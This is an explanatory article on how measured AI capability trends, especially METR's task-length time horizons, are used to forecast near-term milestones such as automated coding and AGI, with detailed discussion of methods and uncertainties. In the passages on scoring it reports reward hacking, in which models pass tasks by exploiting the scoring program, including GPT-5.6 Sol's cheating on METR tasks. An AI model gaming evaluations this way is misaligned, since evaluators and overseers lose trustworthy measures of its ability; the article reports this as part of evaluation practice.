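# Fast-rising measures of individual AI capabilities and what they imply for near-term AI timelines

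## What a capability curve is and how it is used to argue for short timelines

An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI systems will reach some stated level of ability or have some stated effect on the world. Forecasters long relied mainly on expert opinion or the growth of computing power, but many now start from tests of particular skills, such as finishing long programming tasks, solving hard mathematics problems, and reliably finding security flaws in software. Scores on these tests have risen steeply and fairly regularly. If these trends continue for a few more years, AI systems will have abilities that no present system has. People who study the same trends still disagree by a decade or more about when AI will take over research or transform the wider economy.

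### Curves and doubling times

A component capability is one ability that evaluators can test separately from the rest of a job, such as writing code or judging which of two research ideas deserves an experiment. An engineer's or scientist's work combines many such abilities with others that nobody has yet found a good way to test. Evaluators usually measure a component capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. If they give the same benchmark to each new leading model and plot the scores against release dates, the points form a capability curve.

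Many of these curves look roughly exponential, meaning that the quantity keeps doubling over a fixed period, called the doubling time. An exponential trend curves upwards more and more steeply on an ordinary chart, but it is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where each step up the axis multiplies the value instead of adding to it. Forecasters nearly always use a logarithmic chart.

Suppose that a model can complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months. Its successors will manage two-hour tasks after four months, four-hour tasks after eight months and eight-hour tasks after a year. After two years they will manage 64-hour tasks, which is more than a week and a half of full-time work. If the length doubled every seven months instead, it would be about 3.3 hours after one year and just under 11 hours after two. Both rates are based on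 measurements by the evaluation organisation METR, which tracks the length of task that models can complete. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) gives the doubling time as seven months up to mid-2024 and four months since. Because this three-month difference in doubling time makes a sixfold difference in task length after two years, forecasters argue a great deal about how fast the length is doubling.

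A test scored from 0 to 100% cannot follow an exponential for long. Its curve flattens near the top because the models run out of questions to get right, whether or not their underlying ability is still improving. A test is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted under human direction, finds that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. It also warns of contamination, where test questions leak into the data developers use to train their models. Forecasters therefore prefer measures with no built-in maximum, such as task length, or an index that combines results from many benchmarks.

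### The milestones

To draw a timeline from a capability curve, a forecaster must first name the event being predicted. Five milestones recur in the forecasts, and they differ a good deal in how much of the world they involve.

| Milestone | What has to be true | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Coding at one company |
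| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | The company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI | AI research at one company |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and so could automate all white-collar work | All cognitive work |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | No agreed test; often, AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level | Most paid work |
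| Transformative AI | AI has an effect on society comparable to that of the industrial revolution | Society as a whole |

The terms Automated Coder, Superhuman AI Researcher and TED-AI come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines each more exactly. An AI is an Automated Coder if a company could replace all its human programmers with it, using at most 5% of the company's computing power, and still work as fast as it would with human programmers and no AI. The test compares AI alone with people alone, so an AI could pass it even if the company would get more done with both. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to meet that standard and also match a staff whose members all have the "research taste" of the best researcher, using 1% of the company's computing power. Research taste is skill at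 setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results.

The group counts a system as TED-AI if, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It need not automate them all at once, since there might not be enough chips to run that many copies. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* includes a similar caveat in its description of what AI at the level Anthropic has predicted could do.

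An Automated Coder helps a laboratory run experiments faster, but it does not necessarily help anyone choose better ones, because it need not be a good researcher. The step from SAR to TED-AI is more contentious. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, observes that people with long timelines usually dispute this step, on the grounds that an AI that is superb at AI research may still need data from medicine, law or management that research inside an AI company does not supply. The AI Futures Project concedes that its own translation from research ability to general ability is very rough. A TED-AI that existed only in a laboratory would also not yet have transformed society. Sarma and colleagues treat technical capability, deployment and societal transformation as separate forecasting targets.

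Forecasts can differ by decades depending on how the milestone is defined. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of human labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to economic deployment, which takes longer than developing the capability. Deployment can explain only part of the gap, because the question about labour, as the AI Futures Project reports it, was about when occupations would become *automatable*, and a machine that beats people at every task would seem to meet that condition already. Some of the 69-year difference probably reflects the wording of the questions more than the researchers' views on how technology spreads.

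"AGI" causes the most confusion because writers use it for several of these events. In 2025 the AI Futures Project largely stopped using the term except as a loose name for the whole group of milestones, but in its 2026 charts it uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI.

### From computing power to measured abilities

Early forecasters based their predictions on hardware. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg estimated how many operations per second a human brain performs and asked when computers would match that speed. In 1988 Moravec expected human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. Around the turn of the century, Kurzweil and Legg both predicted it would arrive in the late 2020s.

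According to the AI Futures Project's summary, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report switched from estimating the computation needed to run a brain-like system to estimating the computation needed to train one. It also counted improvements in algorithms as if they were additional computing power, which gives a combined quantity that forecasters call effective compute. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE model kept the brain-based requirement and added a feedback loop in which AI takes over part of AI research and so speeds it up. Davidson's original settings gave 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with newer data the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

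By 2025 the AI Futures Project thought it had better evidence than estimates based on the brain. Models could do enough real programming for METR to chart the length of the tasks they completed, and the project extended that chart to a length it judged sufficient for an Automated Coder. The project's model still includes computing power. It uses the METR trend to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, and the growth of chips, staff and automated research to estimate when a company will have that much. During 2026 the project added two more curves, the revenue of the leading AI company and coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it.

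Forecasters who use a capability curve can observe machine ability directly, while those who reason from the brain must guess how biological computation relates to it. But using a curve still requires guessing which score amounts to the milestone. Neither method has much of a track record. The AI Futures Project considers the old brain-based predictions surprisingly good for their age, while Sarma and colleagues note that too few of the field's forecasts have come due to check how well calibrated its forecasters are.

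### The argument in five premises

The case for short timelines, taken apart, needs five premises.

1. Component capabilities are rising fast on measured trends.
2. The measures transfer: a gain on the test appears as a gain in real work.
3. The trends will continue or steepen.
4. Abilities that are unmeasured or lagging will not hold the whole back.
5. A known level on the curve corresponds to the milestone.

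Therefore the milestone is near.

Forecasters seldom state the argument this explicitly, but its steps appear in their writing. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) extrapolate trends in the research taste of AI models, the speed-up that AI company staff report in their own work, and the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation. Each trend reaches a value that they equate with a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 or 2028. They then check these results against a fuller model in which automated research speeds up further progress, which is the effect that "steepen" refers to in premise 3.

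The argument is harder to make for broader milestones. Using a coding curve to predict an Automated Coder relies fairly little on premise 4, because most of what that milestone requires is coding. Using the same curve to predict TED-AI requires either that premise 4 hold for every other kind of cognitive work or that automated AI research supply the missing abilities. For transformative AI, premise 4 must also cover factories, regulators and customers.

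Timelines can be short even if a test overstates real ability. Suppose the overstatement is a factor of a hundred. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concedes that under exponential growth this is only about seven doublings. At four months per doubling, the predicted abilities would arrive 28 months late. But if the overstatement grows with each new model, real ability is improving more slowly than the test scores suggest, and the delay has no such limit. Naam argues that the overstatement is growing.

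The first of the five premises is the easiest to test, and hardly anyone disputes it. Evaluators test it with every major release. Wiblin lists four disagreements that in his view separate people who expect superintelligence around 2028 from people who think it is 15 to 25 years away, and all four concern the later premises. He asks how wide a range of skills AI needs before it can improve itself, whether current training methods leave out some crucial ability such as learning from few examples, whether practice on checkable tasks like coding improves performance on messier ones, and whether automated research would run short of computing power. The difficulty with premise 1 is practical, because METR has to pay skilled people to do a task to learn how long it takes, and longer tasks cost more. The best models have already reached the top of METR's scale.

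Premise 2 has become testable only recently. In September 2026, OpenAI published records of how often AI succeeded at its researchers' own tasks, sorted by task length and month. Google DeepMind followed with similar data for a single period. Outsiders can now compare benchmark results with AI's performance on work that people wanted done, at least for two companies and one kind of work.

Forecasters can't test premise 3 in advance, but they can check a little more of it with each new model. The AI Futures Project uses the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far, which justifies extrapolating for a few years but certainly not for thirty. Forecasters can also watch inputs such as chip production, investment and energy for signs that the growth behind the trend is slowing.

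Premise 4 is weaker. Models have plainly improved at open-ended work such as running a shop, but Wiblin points out that no existing evaluation can show whether they are improving at it faster or more slowly than at tidy, well-specified tasks. The two kinds of work have no common scale, and without measurements of an ability there is no curve to extend.

Forecasters rely almost entirely on judgement to set the level at which the curve meets the milestone. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut the length of task he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete with 80% reliability from three years of human work to one, because a new model had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. A few months later, the AI Futures Project wrote that it was unclear what length corresponds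 to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does.

The project now gives most weight to coding uplift, for which it finds the threshold easier to estimate. Kokotajlo's median estimate of that threshold is a twentyfold speed-up. But uplift is much harder to measure than task length. The evidence he considered on programmers' current uplift ranged from 1.04 times, the low end of a METR study, to 4 times, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff.

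## The length of tasks AI can complete

Task length is easier to measure than uplift because evaluators do not have to compare people working with and without AI. They need a set of tasks, the time skilled people take on each one, and the share of attempts on which each model succeeds. METR uses these to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, and METR kept the same basic method through later revisions.

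### Timing people and running models

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks. The shortest 66 are single steps in a programmer's work that take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as spotting which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 are software tasks from METR's HCAST collection that take between one minute and thirty hours. The last seven are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, and people spend eight hours on each. A typical nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. Writing a script that converts data between formats takes just under an hour, and making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster takes eight hours. Every task is self-contained, and a program can score the result.

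METR hired people with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and timed more than 800 of their attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single very slow attempt raises less than it would raise an ordinary average. METR left out failed attempts, which were common on the longer tasks. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. For 21 tasks, METR's researchers had no usable human times, so they estimated the length themselves.

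A model attempts each task inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools such as a command line and lets it work over many steps. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on each task and counted every run as a success or a failure. On tasks with a graded score, a run succeeds if it reaches a threshold set at human performance. Many tasks come in families of near-variants, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. This limits how much a model can gain from mastering one kind of puzzle that appears in many versions.

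METR also has to catch reward hacking, in which a model passes by exploiting the scoring program without doing the task. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review those runs and correct the scores, according to its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An evaluation involves about a thousand runs and usually takes at least one to two weeks.

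### Reading off a horizon

Models succeed less often at tasks that take people longer. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians use for probabilities, and plots success against the logarithm of human time:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person takes over the task, while *h* and *β* are two numbers that METR fits separately for each model. It chooses the pair that makes the model's actual record of successes and failures most probable. When *t* equals *h* the formula gives exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Turning the formula round gives the horizon for any other success rate *p*:

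$$h_p = h \times 2^{-\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)/\beta}$$

METR writes both formulas with natural logarithms, which changes the numerical value of *β* but none of the horizons.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, is one example. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its horizons on the original suite as 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The first is 10.7 times the second, or 3.42 doublings. The natural log of the odds of success is 1.386 at 80% and 0 at 50%, so it falls by about 0.41 per doubling of task length.

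A slope of 0.41 means that the odds of success shrink by about a third each time the task length doubles, which is a gentle decline. On this curve, Opus 4.5 succeeds at about 71% of one-hour tasks, 43% of eight-hour tasks and 28% of 24-hour tasks. Success rises just as slowly as tasks get shorter, so a user who wants high reliability has to go down to very short tasks. The middle column below shows the horizons the formula implies.

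| Success rate | Horizon on METR's logistic curve | Horizon if the failure rate per minute is constant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds | 4 minutes |

The right-hand column uses a different curve, which Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Ord assumes that a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task would take a human. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. The two curves have the same 50% horizon, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of more than thirty.

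METR does not report 99% horizons because it cannot tell from its data which of these figures is nearer the truth. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) estimates that it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks had broken scoring, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

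Even the 80% horizon is not quite an independent measurement. METR fits only two numbers per model, so improvement on very hard tasks can flatten a model's fitted curve and lower its 80% horizon. This may partly explain why reliability seemed to stall in 2025. On the original suite, the 50% horizon tripled from 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 to 289 minutes for Opus 4.5. The 80% horizon rose only from 20 minutes for o3 to 25 for GPT-5 (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*) and 27 for Opus 4.5.

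In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) tested how well several kinds of curve predicted results on task families held out of the fit. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models did best. A survival curve from the broader class that includes Ord's did about as well as METR's standard curve. If one shared slope is right, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon adds no information to the 50% horizon.

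In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus makes the common complaint that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that users of AI mostly suffer from unreliability. METR usually answers that the 80% horizon grows at the same pace. Kwa and colleagues found that it doubled every 204 days, compared with 207 for the 50% horizon. But both figures come from the same curves, each defined by only two numbers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Marcus is right that there is no trend data for 95% or 99% reliability.

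### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. By the end of 2025, the best models were doing well on many of them. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), which added 73 tasks, removed 15 that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored, and revised another 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

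| Model | Released | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, TH1.1 | 95% interval, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | 1.6–7.5 min |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 min | 5 min | 3–10 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 60 min | 32–106 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min – 3 h 21 min |
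| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min – 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min – 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 11 h 59 min | 5.3–66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | spring 2026 | – | at least 16 h | no reliable interval |

Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs to look for the source of the growth. In 12 of 31 failures, the November version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had not worked. OpenAI's o1, released about a year later, did this in 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, though on harder tasks than those GPT-4 failed. A long task gives a model many chances to make a mistake, so a model that detects and corrects its mistakes can complete much longer tasks.

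In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its fitting program. The program had included a penalty on steep slopes, a standard way to avoid fitting noise, which made every curve slightly too flat. A flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length for strong models and a shorter one for weak models, so the error slightly exaggerated growth. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In the table, the figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction, but those for Opus 4.5 and earlier models do not.

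Even after the correction, Opus 4.6 was far ahead of what METR's own staff had expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, while the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. Cotra does not take the number literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and METR has mostly guessed their lengths. The interval of 5.3 to 66 hours is consistent with a model hardly better than Opus 4.5 or one ten times better.

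The suite contains no task longer than thirty hours, so it can barely distinguish between two models that can both do a day's work. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Marcus replies, correctly, that models still have plenty of room to improve on the existing tasks if the bar is an 80% success rate. Opus 4.6's horizon at that rate is only about 70 minutes. But the improvement would show up on much shorter tasks, which provide little evidence of whether a model can do two days of work or ten.

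Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than all the human timing in the original paper. METR nevertheless released a new suite, TH2, on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. It says the added tasks include some with far longer estimated human times and some that are more open-ended, including tests of judgement, on which models do much worse than at coding. The longer tasks ease the ceiling problem, but if METR has again estimated most of their lengths rather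 than timed them, it has less reason to trust the new horizons than the old ones.

### How firm the doubling time is

METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of models' time horizons, plotted against their release dates. The estimate depends on which tasks and models are included.

| Tasks | Models | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
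| Original paper | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (166–240) | 3.4× |
| Original suite | 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6× |
| Original suite | since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6× |
| TH1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9× |
| Original suite | since 2024 | 109 days | 10× |
| TH1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

A later start year shortens the doubling time whichever task suite METR uses. For a given start year, switching to the newer suite, TH1.1, shortens it by about a fifth, because estimates fell for old models and rose for new ones. GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% and its November version's by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It also changed the software it uses to run the tests, but models score about the same on either.

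Kwa and colleagues also tried the method on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software. The horizon of models released in 2024 doubled about every 70 days on this benchmark, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks. The human times for SWE-bench assume an engineer who already knows the code. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this understates how long the easier problems would take an outsider, which would lower the horizons of the older, weaker models and make the trend look steeper.

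Critics trust the human times less than any other part of the method. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR based its results on a very small and biased sample of people, drawn from its own peers. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on the forum LessWrong in late November 2026 with code written mostly by AI, reanalyzes METR's data, treating each task's length as uncertain. It allows for tasks with few successful attempts, tasks that nobody completed, and the failed attempts that METR leaves out. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but an error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people shifts the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

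Witkin's objection greatly weakens the claim that a model can do twelve hours of human work, but it has much less effect on the claim that horizons double every few months. If METR's contractors were all twice as slow as they should have been, every task would appear twice as long, and so would every model's horizon. On a logarithmic chart, this would move the whole line up without changing its slope, which determines the doubling time.

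An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to more skilled people, and the data to check this are not public. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, has raised a related worry that METR has mostly estimated the lengths of the long tasks and may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

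Suppose, for illustration, that METR's task lengths are right for one-hour tasks but double what they should be for twelve-hour tasks. Opus 4.6's true horizon would then be six hours. The doubling time calculated over the year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 would rise from about 3.2 months to 4.4, and the one calculated over the three years from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 would rise from about 4.5 months to 5.2. Such an error would barely change the three-year trend, but it could account for much of the recent acceleration.

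Even accurate human times may be a poor measure of how hard tasks are for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, and instead estimated the relationship from data on the 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They found that difficulty for AI was nearly the same for two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, but rose steadily with human time outside that range. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from three minutes to thirty than from thirty minutes to five hours.

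Leading models passed through this easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so the rise in those years probably overstates the gain in ability somewhat. The easy stretch cannot explain the twelvefold growth in the horizon from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, in under a year, because all of that growth was above thirty minutes.

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and estimated that it would be reached between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, reaching 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. That would happen in spring 2028 if each doubling takes seven months, or about May 2027 if each takes four. But the assumption of steady doubling may not hold. Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential fitted the data up to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up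 to infinity. However, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable growth models to the TH1.1 data and finds that they match the past equally well but give very different forecasts.

### How uncertain the horizons themselves are

Forecasters who compare a horizon with a fixed threshold, such as the year of human work that Kokotajlo requires for an Automated Coder, need to know how long the horizon is, as well as how fast it is growing. METR's March post recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon in several defensible ways.

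| Method | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for random error in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the correction for random error | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, the 50% horizon drops by a quarter even though METR improved the model's record, while the 80% horizon almost doubles. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks, and the logistic curve treats such failures as almost impossible. The curve has to flatten to fit them, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve can be steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon and raises the 80% horizon.

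Correcting for random error in the task lengths would probably shorten the strongest models' horizons. METR calculates that most individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and most researcher estimates are within a factor of four. With errors this large, the longest measured or estimated lengths are more likely to be too high than too low, and the strongest models' horizons depend on the longest tasks. METR is unsure how large the correction should be, and cannot exclude any reduction from zero to 60%.

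About 15% of the tasks are public, so models could have seen them during training. When METR left them out, most models' horizons moved by less than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. Nearly all of the difference came from a few RE-Bench problems, including one that Opus 4.5 had never solved and Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems, and METR's own checks found no sign of memorised answers. Opus 4.6 is also strong on other tasks that involve optimising programs, so METR thinks the gains are real. If they are, the drop shows how much a leading model's horizon can depend on a few tasks.

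How a handful of runs are scored can matter just as much, and scoring requires judgement when models cheat. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave three different horizons depending on how it scored the cheating, so there is no single horizon to compare with those in the table. A model may cheat on a task it could do honestly because cheating is quicker. Counting such a run as a failure risks understating the model's ability, but counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do.

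Most of METR's alternatives reduce the latest horizons, but counting failed human attempts, one of the largest known corrections, increases them. METR discards these attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Still, someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six hours to finish. When ErnestScribbler counted the failures, horizons rose by 28 to 47%, which would raise a twelve-hour horizon to between fifteen and eighteen hours. It seems fair to put Opus 4.6's horizon somewhere between five hours and a day or more, and to give little weight to a 20% gap between two models.

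*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* also estimates that the 80% horizons are off by a factor of about ten. In METR's own tests, reasonable changes to the curve raised these horizons by up to 100%.

### What a horizon does not mean

The hours on METR's chart measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. When a model succeeds at a task, it is usually several times faster than the person. METR has put considerable effort into correcting misreadings of the chart, the most common being that a model with a two-hour horizon can work alone for two hours.

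A model with a two-hour horizon may succeed reliably at some two-hour tasks and fail reliably at others, rather than having an even chance at each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon on the original suite was a little over two hours. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, never succeeded at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which kind of task they have can predict the outcome much better than they could from the horizon alone.

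The human times used for comparison come from METR's contractors, who see a task for the first time, as a new hire or freelancer would, while most professionals work on projects they know well. Kwa and colleagues found that, on a small set of changes to METR's own software, contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models performed as the contractors' times predicted and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. On that evidence, a model with a twelve-hour horizon might replace between forty minutes and two and a half hours of an experienced maintainer's work.

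The tasks are also mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons in other fields to differ by orders of magnitude. They are tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues scored them on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as scarce resources or a situation that changes while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, although they improved at a similar rate on both. Witkin objects that even the messier tasks are contrived, because a program has to be able to score them and they involve no other people, and METR accepts this description. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in its own laboratory in October 2026.

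A manager cannot hand AI every task shorter than the horizon. METR says some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, particularly if errors are damaging and hard to spot. It also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work AI takes over. A better model may need help half as often, but its mistakes will probably be more complicated and take a person longer to fix.

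Long horizons are also hard to define. METR takes a long task to mean work in which each step depends on earlier ones, such as debugging a complex system where every repair exposes another fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. People who spend months on a long task of this kind usually consult colleagues, and a manager tells them when they have gone off course. The January note considers whether a three-year horizon means being able to complete a three-year project with a normal amount of feedback or with none. It concludes that the question has no right answer, because METR's tasks at that time involved no interaction with people.

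## Curves for other abilities: cyber security, mathematics, abstract reasoning and computer use

The software-related fields in which METR measures time horizons may be special cases. Programmers have published enormous amounts of code for models to learn from. A computer can also check whether a program works, so developers can train models on programming by trial and error. If abilities rise this fast only under such conditions, forecasters have little reason to expect the same trend in medicine or management. Measures of other abilities can partly test this, although most of them exist because someone found an easy way to score the answers.

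### METR's comparison across domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looks for the same trend in other kinds of tasks. METR ran hardly any new experiments and instead chose nine existing benchmarks for which it could estimate how long the tasks take people and find public scores for many leading models. The benchmarks include science questions (GPQA Diamond), contest mathematics (MATH and mock papers for the AIME, an American school competition), programming puzzles (LiveCodeBench), and computer and browser use (OSWorld and WebArena).

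METR's original method needs each model's result on each task, but most public leaderboards give a single percentage. Where a leaderboard splits its scores by difficulty, METR fits a horizon *h* and a slope *β* for each model, much as it does for software. One overall score cannot determine two unknowns, so in the other cases METR assumes a slope of about 0.6, the average on its own tasks. It then searches for the horizon at which the logistic curve, averaged over all the tasks, reproduces the model's actual score *s*:

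$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[c_i + \frac{1-c_i}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t_i)}}\right]$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs for each task, and *c* is the chance of guessing the answer, which is a quarter on a question with four options. METR tested this shortcut on its own software tasks, for which it already had results. The new results were always within a factor of two of the originals and usually within 25%.

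The human times are much rougher than those for software tasks. Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on the MATH problems, getting 24 of 28 right. For the programming puzzles, he used times he remembered from preparing for job interviews: 8 minutes for an easy one, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one. METR had no benchmark for Tesla's self-driving software, so it used drivers' reports of how far their cars went before they had to take over. It converted distance into time by assuming 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways, and counted an hour without intervention as success at a one-hour task.

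Software, programming puzzles, contest mathematics and science questions all had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. METR's own software tasks were in the middle of this group. Computer use had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, but they grew at a similar rate. Tesla's software improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

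At a doubling time of four months, closing a hundredfold gap takes a little over two years, which fits METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. At Tesla's rate, the same improvement takes 11 years. But the Tesla figures are weak evidence about self-driving in general. Owners may use the software mostly where they trust it, and METR thinks Waymo, which does not publish the necessary data, is probably far ahead.

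For some abilities, METR could not calculate a meaningful horizon because tasks that take people longer are not much harder for models. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would give a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but watching a longer video does not require more steps the way debugging a larger program does. Similarly, on a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did about equally well on cheap and expensive jobs.

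METR's comparison therefore shows that software is fairly typical of the tasks in benchmarks, though these tasks don't represent work as a whole. METR points out that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that its nine benchmarks hardly test the main skills of either. People may also tend to build benchmarks for abilities that are about to improve, since a test on which every model scores zero for years is of little use.

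### Cyber security

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, calculates time horizons for hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system, such as a website. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate how long the rest would take. It reports the 80% horizon and allows each model 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

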